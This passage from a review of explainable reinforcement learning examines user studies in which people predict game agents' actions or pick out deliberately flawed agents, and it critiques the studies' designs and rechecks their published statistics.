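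The experiment shows that people can use a plainly stated fact about an agent in the next two rounds of a very small game. It doesn't show whether this carries over to more complicated behaviour. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also built explanations for Crafter, a game modelled on Minecraft, using fifteen influence predictors. For that game, they report only computer checks of how well the predictors match the agent, and no human predictions.

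### Altered states the agent could actually reach

Most programs for making counterfactual states search for the smallest visible change, so they may produce a state that the agent could reach only after many moves, or never. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) instead searches for a state that the agent could easily reach from its current one.

Their program starts from the current state and builds a tree of possible future moves. It looks for a sequence of moves A that ends in a state where the agent would take the other action, and scores each sequence by a weighted sum:

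L = α × R + β × F + γ × S

R is the number of moves in the sequence. F is one minus the probability that the agent would make those moves under its own policy. The environment can change along the way, so S is one minus the share of simulated runs that end with the agent taking the other action. The program shows the user the state at the end of the sequence with the lowest L.

The game is played on a 5 × 5 grid, where the agent has to shoot a dragon. The agent can shoot only along a clear row or column, and trees and walls may block its line. It can chop these down, but they can grow back. If a user asks why the agent moved up instead of shooting, the program might show a position a move or two later, where the agent has a clear line to the dragon.

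Gajcin and Dusparic compared these explanations with those of GANterfactual-RL, a program that uses a neural network to redraw the state directly. They recruited 153 people online and kept the 121 who passed attention checks, of whom 63 saw explanations from RACCER and 58 saw explanations from GANterfactual-RL. For each of two agents, participants studied ten states, each shown with the agent's action and two altered states, one in which the agent would chop and one in which it would shoot. They then predicted the agent's actions in ten new states without seeing explanations. The paper doesn't specify how many options they had. If "any direction" means four directions, the agent has six actions, and choosing among all six would make the chance level 17%.

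The RACCER group predicted 76.19% of the actions correctly and the GANterfactual-RL group 70.94%, a difference of about one correct prediction in twenty. The difference is significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.0185), which checks only for an advantage in the expected direction.

Every group saw explanations, so the result is hard to interpret. Both kinds of explanation may have helped, or neither, or RACCER's may have had no effect while GANterfactual-RL's misled people. The last possibility is plausible, because in the researchers' automatic tests on this game, the agent took the stated action in only 58% of the states that GANterfactual-RL produced, compared with all of RACCER's. The baseline explanations were therefore often false, although the researchers filtered out unrealistic states before the user study. RACCER's five-point lead is small for a comparison with such a weak baseline.

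The choice of test states matters here too. The researchers first selected important moments with a version of the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, and found that shooting was the right action in nearly all of them. Anyone who always answered "shoot" would have scored very well. They changed the selection to get a wider mix, but they don't report for how many of the final test states "shoot" was still the right answer.

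Although the same participants could predict about three quarters of the agents' actions, they did little better than chance at telling which agent had which preference. One agent preferred cheap routes and the other quick ones, and participants had to choose the right agent for a user who cared about cost and for one who cared about speed. The RACCER group chose correctly 53% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 59%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

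### When the explanation is on the screen

In the experiments described so far, people had to remember what they had learned. In two more recent studies, they could see the explanation while making their predictions. This is easier for participants, but it increases the risk that the explanation gives away the answer.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, from 2025, tested 29 people on a simulated search-and-rescue mission. An engineer who can clear rubble and a medic who can heal victims move through a grid of rooms. The agents follow one of several strategies. For example, a searching engineer explores all the rooms before clearing anything, while a rescuing one clears rubble as soon as possible. These probably weren't deep reinforcement learning agents, since the researchers used hand-written rules for their automatic tests in the same environment so they would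 know the true reason for each action.

The explanation method, called Path, trains a decision tree to copy the agent's behaviour. For a given state, it reads off the conditions along the branch that leads to the agent's action, such as whether room 3 is still unexplored. A language model then turns these conditions into a few sentences. If the branch checks only for unexplored rooms and not for rubble, the language model can infer that the agent is searching.

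Participants watched the agent move and predicted its next action. Then they read one of four explanations, marked anything in it that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again. Besides Path, there were two other automatic explanations. State was text from a language model given only examples of the agent's states and actions, and Template put the branch conditions into stock phrases. A human expert wrote the fourth explanation.

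The results are *odds ratios*, which divide the odds of a correct prediction in one condition by the odds in another. The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. With Path, the odds of a correct prediction were 4.0 times as high as with no explanation (p < 0.01). For example, if participants got half their first predictions right, they would get 80% right after reading Path's explanations. The odds with Path did not differ significantly from those with the human expert's explanations.

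The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times as high with Path as with State, and 18 times as high as with Template. Since the odds with Path were only 4 times as high as with no explanation, this implies that State and Template explanations made people's predictions worse. Dividing 4.0 by 14.15 gives an odds ratio of 0.28, so somebody with an even chance of being right without an explanation would have about a 22% chance with a State explanation. This estimate is rough because the published ratios may come from separate regressions, but the direction of the effect is fairly clear.

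The researchers' own marking of the explanations suggests why. They looked at ambiguous states, in which an agent's move fits both searching and rescuing. For agents that were searching, Path explanations named the right strategy in 18 of 20 cases (half from the engineer, half from the medic) and State explanations in none. Without the branch conditions, the language model defaulted to the explanation that an agent on a rescue mission would go and rescue somebody. A participant who believed this about a searching engineer would have wrongly expected it to turn towards the rubble.

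Given this, it's puzzling that predictions were not significantly worse after explanations that contained false statements than after explanations that didn't. Statements that participants *believed* to be false were associated with lower accuracy only in the comparison between Path and the human expert. Participants also couldn't tell which statements were false, as their marks had no significant relation to the real errors (p > 0.05). With 29 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Many false statements may also have been about details that don't matter for the next move, while an explanation that gives the wrong strategy can mislead people even if every detail in it is true.

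The researchers also had a language model predict the agent's next action from the Path explanations, which gives some idea of how much the explanations revealed. The language model was right 80% of the time when a rescuing agent was still on its way to a distant room or victim. This fell to 40% when the agent was about to reach its goal, because the branch conditions concerned that goal and not the next one. An explanation that names the agent's destination reveals most of the steps on the way there, and this probably accounts for part of the human improvement.

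The other study with a visible explanation is *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It uses MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which a blue and a red player gather resources, build barracks and produce units that fight. The method is meant to avoid drawing causal diagrams by hand. Experts still choose the quantities, here the number of units of each type, but the program finds the arrows between them. For every pair of quantities, it fits a statistical model of how one changes when the other is higher and the rest are held fixed. It draws an arrow only if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign.

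A diagram for a single state has a weight on each arrow. In one published example, more blue barracks lead to more blue ranged units, which lead to fewer red heavy units. A few steps later in the game, a ranged unit from the new barracks destroys a red heavy unit.

Zhang and colleagues recruited eight people with more than seven years' experience of strategy games. Given a state, the participants answered a multiple-choice question about what would happen a few steps later, which is slightly different from predicting the agent's next action. Each participant answered questions under two conditions, with different questions in each. In one, they could look at the causal diagram. In the other, they could look at earlier states of the game and at SHAP values, numbers that divide the credit for a program's output among its inputs.

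All 8 answers were correct with the diagram, and 4 of 8 were correct without it. Each person appears to have answered one question per condition. If so, only four people did better in one condition than in the other, and all four would do better in the same condition by chance one time in eight. Only one condition gave people access to earlier states, so the explanation wasn't the only difference between the two. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and say they didn't design it for statistical comparisons. The remarks people made while working may be more useful. One expert couldn't understand why two units each reduced the number of the other until the experimenter explained that this was a trade-off in production.

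### Why these results look better than the tank experiment

How well participants predicted the agent's actions probably depended largely on what they had to work out. In the up-or-down game, they needed only a single fact about a colour, and in the rescue mission it was often enough to know which of two strategies the agent was following. The distal explanations gave a threshold and the action that comes next. In the tank game, by contrast, people who saw reward bars had to estimate how several kinds of future reward would add up on a map they had never seen, and the explanations gave them no short rule for this. This account remains a guess, because none of the experiments deliberately varied what participants had to work out.

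The researchers' choices may also have favored their own methods. In each of the six experiments, they were testing a method of their own, and they chose the game, the test states and the competing explanations. Their methods did well compared with no explanation, but their lead over other explanations was often small or not significant. Where the lead was large, as in the rescue mission, the competing explanation seems to have been misleading.

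The percentages below can't be compared between rows, because the chance levels differ.

| Study | Participants | Compared with | Explanation visible during the test? | Options | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | 120 online, four groups | No explanation; relevant-variable explanations | No | Three, possibly including "I don't know" | 68% with abstract causal explanations, 53% with none, 56% with relevant-variable |
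| *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* | 90 online, each in all three conditions | No explanation; causal explanations | No | Three actions and "I don't know" | Base-building: 60% with distal, 53% causal, 38% none. Rescue: 80%, 71%, 62% |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | 81 online, four groups | No explanation; heat map; Q-values | No, shown after each answer | Two | Both predictions right: 86% with experiential, 55% none, 63% heat map, 67% Q-values |
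| Gajcin and Dusparic | 121 online, two groups | GANterfactual-RL; no group without explanations | No | Not specified; the agent has about six actions | 76% with RACCER, 71% with GANterfactual-RL |
| *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* | 29 students, before and after reading | No explanation; two automatic methods; a human expert | Yes, for the second prediction | Not specified | Odds 4 times as high as with no explanation; no significant difference from the human expert |
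| Zhang and colleagues | 8 experts, each in both conditions | SHAP values and earlier states | Yes | Multiple choice, number not specified | 8 of 8 with the diagram, 4 of 8 without |

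## Why action prediction is hard to use as a test

People's prediction scores depend heavily on which game, states and answer options the researchers choose. Some researchers think the task itself is the problem and that participants should be given a different one. Together they give about half a dozen reasons, some much better than others.

### Agents that succeed in unintuitive ways

Olson and colleagues considered testing their counterfactual states by asking participants to predict the agent's actions. They instead asked participants to pick out a flawed agent, because they thought prediction could be too difficult in Atari and real-time strategy games. As evidence, they cited the tank experiment at Oregon State University, which Matthew Olson had also worked on. By their account, predictions in that experiment were sometimes worse than random guessing, because agents can succeed in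 ways that people find unintuitive.

The description "worse than random guessing" fits at most four of the fourteen decisions in that experiment. At points 10 and 12, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing, and at point 4 only 23% of all participants were right. But at points 2, 3, 5 and 13, at least 75% of the people given no explanation were right.

The reason Anderson and colleagues give is also only partly supported. Participants clearly found some of the agent's choices unintuitive, but it's less clear that those choices were successful. The researchers say the agent chose well "in most situations", but they don't show that this includes the decisions that puzzled participants. The agent probably ignored enemy tanks because it got no reward for damaging them, which reflects how the researchers defined the rewards more than clever play.

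Olson and colleagues also cite the StarCraft II experiment by Madumal and colleagues as a case where action prediction is feasible. StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game too, so the type of game can't explain the difference. The answer format might explain it. Anderson and colleagues point out that the StarCraft participants chose from a short list of actions, while their own participants could click on anything the tank could attack.

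A test can be working even when people score below chance. Everyone in the reward-bar group picked the wrong target at point 10, which suggests that they had false beliefs about the agent, and a test of understanding should detect those. But a decision that everyone gets wrong, or everyone gets right, can't show which explanation is better. Researchers can try out the test states beforehand and keep those of medium difficulty. In the tank game, dropping the four easiest and four hardest decisions would leave six. This would make the comparison between explanations fairer, but the average score would no longer show how predictable the agent is overall.

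### Correct answers from shallow knowledge

In January 2025, Gyevnar and Towers compared several ways of testing explanations on people and listed easy guessing as a drawback of action prediction. As a made-up example, suppose the tank must attack one of four targets, two of which are enemies. Someone who picks at random is right 25% of the time, while someone who knows only that the agent attacks enemies can guess between those two and be right 50% of the time. That person does twice as well as chance without knowing how the agent chooses between enemies, which may be what the explanation was meant to convey.

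A standard correction for guessing is

corrected score = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

where g is the accuracy expected from guessing. If a group gets 60% right and g is 25%, the corrected score is 0.47, so the group has covered almost half the distance from guessing to perfection. If g is 50%, the corrected score is only 0.20. The same 60% can look respectable or poor, depending on what counts as guessing.

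This is a good reason not to read much into a score that merely beats chance. It matters less when comparing groups, because people in the control group can also work out that the agent attacks enemies. Researchers could also offer only the enemies as options, so that people who know only that the agent attacks enemies would score no better than chance.

A correct prediction can also rest on a doubtful reason. One participant in the tank experiment correctly predicted the attack at point 10, saying it would let the agent "maintain its HP" (health points). Yet Anderson and colleagues deducted points from the written descriptions for claiming that the agent tries to preserve its own health. The marking may have been too strict, since they also suggest that the agent's health might have been key to this decision. Another participant wrote "I'll attack the enemy, not my ally", as if they were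 the one playing. Researchers can catch such cases by asking for reasons along with the predictions, as Anderson and colleagues did, but sorting the reasons takes a lot of work.

### Wrong answers that mean little

Some wrong predictions are almost no evidence of how well a person understands the agent. Suppose the agent's Q-values are 100 for attacking the small fort, 99 for the large fort, and −50 and −80 for two friendly towns, so it attacks the small fort. A participant who predicts the large fort has understood nearly everything that matters here but gets zero points, the same as someone who predicts an attack on a town.

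Near ties like this also limit how well anyone can do. If four of ten test states are near ties, a person who gets the other six right and can only guess between two actions on the ties will average 8 out of 10. The limit is stricter for agents that choose at random according to the network's probabilities. If such an agent has a 55% chance of shooting and a 45% chance of moving left, even somebody who knows these probabilities can be right only 55% of the time. Researchers can avoid this second problem by asking for the agent's most probable action.

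Partial credit helps with the first problem. Under the loss-in-value score that Koujalgi and colleagues used, a participant would lose 1 point for predicting the large fort and 150 for predicting the first town. But when they rescored the tank experiment this way, they still found no significant difference between the groups. Near ties are a weakness of right-or-wrong marking, but there's no sign that they obscured an effect in that experiment.

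Researchers could also test people only on states where the best action is much better than the others. This can make the answers easier to guess, as in Gajcin and Dusparic's dragon game, where shooting was the right action in nearly all the important states.

### Flaws that rarely change the next action

The best argument for other tasks concerns flawed agents.

 

Suppose a sound agent and a flawed one choose the same action in 95% of states. A participant who has learned exactly how the sound agent behaves, and does not know that the other is flawed, would still predict the flawed agent's actions correctly 95% of the time.

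A short test may not reveal the problem. If researchers draw 20 states at random, the chance that the two agents agree in all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In that case, the participant gets full marks. The researchers would need 59 random states for a 95% chance of including at least one where the agents differ. The tank experiment had 14 decisions and the StarCraft II test had eight clips.

Researchers can address this by testing people on the states where the two agents differ, since a participant who knows only the sound agent will get all of them wrong. This works in a laboratory, where researchers have both agents to compare. An inspector who has a single agent and suspects a flaw has no sound copy to compare it with, and so can't know which states to look at. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation would help that inspector therefore have good reason to ask participants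 to look for the flaw directly.

### Large action spaces and long games

Action prediction is easiest to set up when an agent has only a few possible actions. A robot arm that can turn each joint by any angle has infinitely many, so a questionnaire can't list them all. Gyevnar and Towers suggest showing participants a subset. The researchers then have to invent the wrong answers, and the test's difficulty depends on how plausible those answers are.

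One question Zhang and colleagues asked their strategy-game experts shows both the remedy and its limits. The enemy is about to build heavy units, and the participant has to choose which of eight plans the agent will follow in response. One plan is to harvest resources and then build more workers. The other seven all start with a barracks and differ in what the agent builds next, such as ranged units, light units or both. Random guessing would be right one time in eight. But someone who could predict only the next action, building a barracks, would rule out just one plan.

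This supports another of Gyevnar and Towers's objections, that people learn little from single actions when an agent takes hundreds or thousands of them to reach a goal. Researchers would have to go through hundreds of explanations and might still not grasp the larger pattern. Many of the actions also don't matter much. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier study by Huang and colleagues in which participants chose among four manoeuvres of a self-driving car, such as slowing down or merging behind another vehicle. These decisions are critical when the motorway is busy, but hardly any of them are when it is empty.

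Gyevnar and Towers mention that researchers could ask people to predict the next several actions instead of one, but this quickly gets difficult. Someone who is right 80% of the time at each step, with independent errors, will get five steps in a row right only 33% of the time. They also have to predict how each action will change the game.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (October 2025), Towers and colleagues also argue that studies should ask participants about the agent's goal, because researchers train these agents to maximise total reward over a whole game, not to get any single action right. This argument is weaker than it seems. Q-values already include future rewards, so an agent that acts on them chooses even its next action based on expected long-term reward.

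The same action can serve many goals. Ms. Pac-Man might turn left to eat a dot, to escape a ghost or to run into one. The experiment by Towers and colleagues provides some evidence for this. Participants who read a description of the agent's next action identified its goal only 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. So a person can know what an agent will do next and still have little idea of its goal. A person who knows the goal may also have no idea how the agent will pursue it.

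### Explanations that may not name the action

Gyevnar and Towers also object that an explanation of the test state can't name the agent's action.

Even an explanation that doesn't name the action can make the test trivial. *ReShap* (2026) showed 50 people states from Ms. Pac-Man with a decision tree and asked which action the tree would choose. The answer is at the end of the branch that matches the state, so the test measures whether people can read the tree, not whether they can predict the neural network it stands in for. The researchers chose this tree partly because it played better than the network, so the two can't always have chosen the same action.

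However, the restriction no longer applies if people study the explanations first and are then tested on new states. In Gyevnar and Towers's own example, participants learn from the Q-values in various situations before they predict an action in another one.

Gyevnar and Towers acknowledge that other tasks have similar restrictions. An explanation can't state the agent's goal if participants have to identify it. And if participants have to say what change to the state would alter the agent's choice, a counterfactual state would give them the answer.

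### The case for keeping it

Gyevnar and Towers also list advantages of action prediction: the answers are easy to verify, and the task works in any environment. They compare action prediction with other tasks using a small game in which farmers grow crops, skeletons try to kill everyone, and the agent controls a soldier.

| Task | Correct answer in their example | Main difficulty for researchers |
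|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | The soldier moves north | Awkward with very many actions, and sometimes easy to guess |
| Predict the next sub-goal | It crosses the nearest bridge | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal, so researchers may have to label states by hand |
| Identify the overall goal | It puts protecting the villager before killing skeletons | They need several reward functions and an agent trained on each |
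| Find a change that alters the action | Move the villager three tiles nearer | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |

To test action prediction, researchers need only one agent and a record of what it does. They don't have to plant a defect, which can be difficult. Olson and colleagues tried several defects before finding one that wasn't obvious to participants and didn't ruin the agent's play. The correct answer to a prediction question also doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the agent.

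Prediction also matters for its own sake. A driver in the next lane needs to know whether the car is about to merge, but doesn't need to know how its designers defined the rewards. Gyevnar and Towers classify action prediction as a test for debugging, but one of their examples of teamwork depends on it. In it, a person controlling the villager learns that the soldier intends to cross the bridge, and moves closer so that the soldier can attack the nearest skeletons while the villager keeps farming. The measures they propose for teamwork, such as the team's final score, are less direct, and they note that a team can complete its task without any explanation.

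The right test depends on what the explanation is for. Action prediction suits explanations meant for people who share a road or a workspace with an agent. It's a poor test of whether an inspector could spot a rare flaw, and choosing different test states won't fix that unless the researchers already know where the flaw appears.

### Did researchers move on?

In 2017, before any of the main prediction experiments, Greydanus and colleagues asked people to spot agents that had learned to rely on the wrong part of the screen. The dates therefore don't support the idea that researchers began with action prediction, found it inadequate and replaced it.

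Researchers have since added many other tasks. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), participants looked at 36 still frames from Amidar, an Atari maze game, and predicted how well each of three agents would perform. For *xSRL* (2024), researchers recruited 270 people, 30 for each study, and asked what an agent would probably do, whether it was acting to reach its goal, avoid a risky area or respond to an attack, and whether it would arrive safely.

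| Year | Study | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Greydanus and colleagues | Spotted flawed agents |
| 2018 | Iyer and colleagues | Predicted the next action |
| 2019 | Anderson and colleagues | Predicted the next action and described the agent |
| 2019 | Madumal and colleagues | Predicted the next action |
| 2020 | *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* | Predicted the next action |
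| 2021 | Olson and colleagues | Picked out a flawed agent |
| 2021 | *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Predicted how well agents would perform |
| 2022 | Alabdulkarim and colleagues | Predicted the agent's direction |
| 2023 | Gajcin and Dusparic | Predicted the next action and matched agents to users |
| 2024 | *xSRL* | Predicted the action, its motive and the outcome |
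| 2025 | *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* | Predicted the next action and compared explanations |
| 2025 | *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* | Identified the cause of a failure |
| 2025 | Towers and colleagues | Identified the agent's goal |
| 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | Predicted the agent's plan |
| 2026 | *ReShap* | Worked out a decision tree's action |

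Researchers kept using prediction tests after Olson and colleagues had argued against them, often alongside another task. Sometimes the prediction task had a different purpose. In the preliminary study for the distal explanations, the researchers asked 30 people to predict the StarCraft II agent's next action only to get them thinking about its behaviour before they explained it in their own words. The researchers described the prediction task as unimportant to the study's objectives.

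It's harder to say how common each task is. Towers and colleagues write that earlier research focused mainly on predicting the next action, but they cite only four studies for this. They also report that Milani and colleagues surveyed 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning and found user studies in just 16, which took a wide variety of approaches. That figure isn't broken down by task. Saulières surveys papers published up to 2024 but classifies them by what each method explains and how, not by what participants had to do.

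Gyevnar and Towers, by contrast, write that researchers overwhelmingly prefer automatic measures, such as how faithfully an explanation matches the agent, and that those who do recruit people commonly ask them to rate the explanation. If so, action prediction may be the most common test of what people can *do* with an explanation and still be rare in the field as a whole.

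## Picking out the defective one of two agents

The two main defect-detection experiments took place at Oregon State University. Participants watched a sound agent and a flawed one and said which was which. One experiment used saliency maps and the other counterfactual states, and in both, more people picked the right agent after seeing the explanations. The evidence is stronger for counterfactual states, although the published statistics contain errors and the planted flaw suits that type of explanation unusually well.

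### An agent that reads its moves off the screen

Greydanus and colleagues built their flawed agent for Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of every frame to mark the move that a strong "expert" agent would most probably make. Then they trained a new agent to imitate the expert. This agent could find the right move from the hint pixels without learning anything about the ball. They trained a control agent the same way but with random hint pixels, so it had to learn from the game itself.

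Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all these agents scored at least as well as humans on average. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the agent that used the hints would presumably fail as soon as the hints were removed.

They then showed 31 students a video of each agent and asked which one had the more robust strategy. The students watched the same videos again with saliency maps on top, and answered again. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

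| | Can't tell | Agent that used the hints | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 5 (16.1%) | 15 (48.4%) | 11 (35.5%) |
| Video with saliency maps | 5 (16.1%) | 8 (25.8%) | 18 (58.1%) |

The researchers also asked what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. From the plain videos, 67.7% of participants thought the flawed agent was using the ball. With the saliency maps, the same percentage correctly named the hint pixels. For the control agent, the share who named the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%, probably because the maps also marked the paddle and the bricks.

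Although 21 people worked out that the flawed agent was using the hints, only 18 chose the control agent as more robust. At least three must have understood what the flawed agent was doing without counting it as a weakness. This is not unreasonable, since the hints were always there in the videos. The answer depends on what people take "robust" to mean.

Greydanus and colleagues report no significance test. Each student answered twice, so a suitable test is McNemar's, which looks only at the people who switched. If b people switch to the right answer and c people switch away from it, then

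p = 2 × [C(b+c, 0) + C(b+c, 1) + … + C(b+c, c)] / 2^(b+c)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. This is the probability of a split at least that uneven if each switch were a coin toss. Correct answers rose by seven, so b is c + 7. If nobody switched away, p is 0.016, and if one person did, it is 0.039. With two it is 0.065, which is no longer significant. The paper doesn't give these numbers, but participants generally wrote that they had switched to the control agent after noticing that the other one attended to "the green dots", so there were probably few switches in the opposite direction.

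Everyone saw the saliency maps second, and no group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the improvement could come from a second look, though that seems unlikely to explain why so many people named the hint pixels. The flaw was also about as easy as possible to spot with a saliency map, because the agent was using the wrong part of the screen and the map could mark that part.

### Testing the stories that people get from saliency maps

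The students were looking for a known defect, so their answers could be checked. Researchers who use saliency maps to explain an ordinary agent usually don't know whether their explanation is true. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims using saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

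Some claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It's not clear what observation would show instead that the agent had understood the diver correctly and shot it anyway.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of Atari games in which they could change the state directly. Unlike blurring a patch of the picture, changing the state produces a proper frame of the game.

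The best-known example comes from Breakout, where strong agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind the wall. The saliency map may light up around the tunnel, but the researchers found that this brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen. It changed when they shifted the bricks sideways, and also when they moved the ball and paddle along with the bricks. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright area should have followed the tunnel.

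In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every so often, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, while the saliency map stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become brighter on the map as they approach the player. Across 1,000 frames there was practically no such relation, and moving the enemies nearer or farther away made no difference to their brightness either.

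Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are for exploring, not explaining, and their Amidar example supports both parts of this. The map highlighted the displayed score, which a sensible player would ignore, and the agent's play really did depend on it. But the map didn't show how the agent used the score, or which changes to it would harm its play most. To find that out, they had to change the score and watch the agent. The equivalent check for the Breakout agent would be to scramble the hint pixels.

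The study covered only three stories in two games, which the researchers chose by watching for unusual or popular patterns. This is enough to show that a plausible story can be wrong, but not to show how often that happens.

### A Space Invaders agent that can't see its own ship

Olson and colleagues had a practical use in mind: somebody who isn't an expert in machine learning has to decide whether an agent is fit to deploy. To find a flaw that people wouldn't notice from the agent's play, they tried hiding five different things from a Space Invaders agent:

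| Hidden from the agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Half of the screen | It played only in the half it could see |
| The bullets | It spent most of the game under the barriers |
| The barriers | No effect, because it learned where they were |
| The enemies | The researchers couldn't train it to play well |
| Its own ship | It played well, and the flaw was hard to see |

The agent that couldn't see its ship needed 160 million steps of training, compared with 50 million for the normal one. After that, the two had almost the same average score in the ordinary game, so the flaw lies in what the agent can see rather than in how well it scores.

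The program creates a counterfactual state by redrawing the frame from new action probabilities and a short code that hides the agent's action. A network called the encoder produces the code, here 16 numbers, and another called the generator redraws the frame. A setting called λ controls how much weight the encoder gives to hiding the action.

The program chooses the new probabilities by starting from the 256 internal numbers on which the agent bases its choice and looking for a similar set that makes the other action, a′, more likely. It works with a compressed version of these numbers, w, and minimises ‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′)), where w₀ is the compressed version for the real frame and π(a′) is the probability of a′ at w. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely.

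This procedure reveals the missing ship because the ship never moves in the flawed agent's counterfactual states, whereas it can move in a normal agent's. A normal agent's next action depends on where its ship is, so the encoder has to leave out much of the ship's position, and the generator has to reconstruct it from the action probabilities. Changing those probabilities can therefore move the ship. The flawed agent's probabilities contain little or no information about the ship, so the encoder can keep its position, and the ship stays in place when the probabilities change.

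In a preliminary study, 30 people rated how real pictures looked, from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, the counterfactual states 4.00, and pictures from a simplified version of the program 1.93.

### What the 60 participants did

The main study had two groups of 30 people, none of them experts in machine learning. Everyone played Space Invaders for five minutes, then watched one full game by each agent. The researchers told participants that one agent had a sensor malfunction. Participants said which agent it was, or that they couldn't tell, and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

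They then studied 20 screenshots, ten for each agent, without knowing which agent was which. Next to each screenshot they saw an altered state in which the agent was supposed to choose another action, and a copy of the screenshot with the differences highlighted in blue. For every screenshot, they ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. At the end, they each saw a chart of their own ticks for each agent and answered the original questions again.

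One group saw generated counterfactual states, and the other saw *nearest-neighbour* examples, which are real frames from a collection of 25 million. To choose each example, the program looked at the frames where the agent took a different action and picked the most similar one, as measured by the agent's internal numbers.

| Group | Wrong agent | Right agent | Can't tell | Named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
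| Generated states, before | 10 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Generated states, after | 2 | 27 | 1 | 18 (60%) |
| Nearest neighbours, before | 9 | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours, after | 9 | 14 | 7 | 5 (17%) |

People were somewhat better than chance at identifying the flawed agent by watching it play, although Olson and colleagues write that they couldn't do it. Before seeing any explanation, 36 people in the two groups picked the right agent and 19 picked the wrong one. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. People must have picked up a slight hint from the videos, though none of them worked out what the flaw was.

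### Rechecking the statistics

The results for the generated states are solid, but the published tests are not the right ones. Each person answered twice, and the researchers used Pearson's chi-square test, which doesn't take this into account. They report p = 0.0011 for the improvement from 17 to 27. That figure comes out if the first round of answers serves as the expected result for the second:

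(2 − 10)²/10 + (27 − 17)²/17 + (1 − 3)²/3 = 13.6

This assumes that any other 30 people would have given the same answers in the first round. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers give p = 10⁻⁹ for the same improvement.

McNemar's test uses the number of people who switched in each direction, which the paper doesn't report. But only three people failed to pick the right agent at the end, so at most three can have switched away from it. Correct answers rose by ten, so ten more people switched to the right agent than away from it, which leaves four possible pairs of numbers.

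| Switched away from the right agent | Switched to the right agent | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.021 |

The improvement is significant in every case.

The more serious mistake concerns the nearest-neighbour examples. In one passage, Olson and colleagues report that these also made people significantly more successful at identifying the flawed agent (p = 0.0009). Their own table shows that correct answers fell from 19 to 14. The same calculation explains how this happened:

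(9 − 9)²/9 + (14 − 19)²/19 + (7 − 2)²/2 = 13.8

Of this total, 12.5 comes from the rise in "can't tell" answers from two to seven. The test can show that the answers changed, but not whether they improved. A later passage correctly describes a drop, with p = 0.14.

The drop can't reach significance on McNemar's test. Even if five people switched away from the right agent and none switched to it, p would be 0.0625, and any other possibility gives a higher value. The researchers conclude that "No explanation is better than a bad explanation". That may be true, but a non-significant drop of five people is weak support for it.

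The calculation is simpler for naming the flaw, because nobody named it correctly the first time, so nobody could change from a correct answer to a wrong one. An increase from 0 to 18 correct answers gives p < 0.00001. An increase from 0 to 5 gives p = 0.0625, but the paper reports it as significant, with p = 0.014.

Comparing the two groups at the end is more informative than comparing before with after, since both groups saw the same screenshots, ticked the same boxes and got the same kind of chart. With generated states, 27 of 30 people picked the right agent and 18 named the flaw, compared with 14 and 5 of 30 with nearest neighbours. Fisher's exact test, which suits two separate groups, gives p = 0.0006 for picking the agent and p = 0.001 for naming the flaw. These figures assume that the groups were alike to begin with. The researchers don't explain how they assigned people to groups,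 but the nearest-neighbour group did slightly better before the explanations, so there's no sign that it was weaker.

Chance level for naming the flaw is 12.5%, a one-in-two chance of picking the right agent times a one-in-four chance of picking the right object. If people guess at random, five or more out of 30 will be right about a third of the time, so the 17% in the nearest-neighbour group is no better than guessing. But people weren't guessing at random before the explanations, because the chance that none of 60 random guessers would name the ship is less than one in 1,000. They had other suspicions, such as one participant's that the flawed agent couldn't see the barriers, because the barriers had more damage on the side facing the ship. The 60% is more impressive because the generated states had to change beliefs like this.

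### A flaw that suits the explanation

The best reason for caution is that participants could find this flaw without learning what would make the agent choose a different action. They only had to notice which object never moved. Someone who ticked every object that changed could find the answer from the ship's very short bar in the chart at the end.

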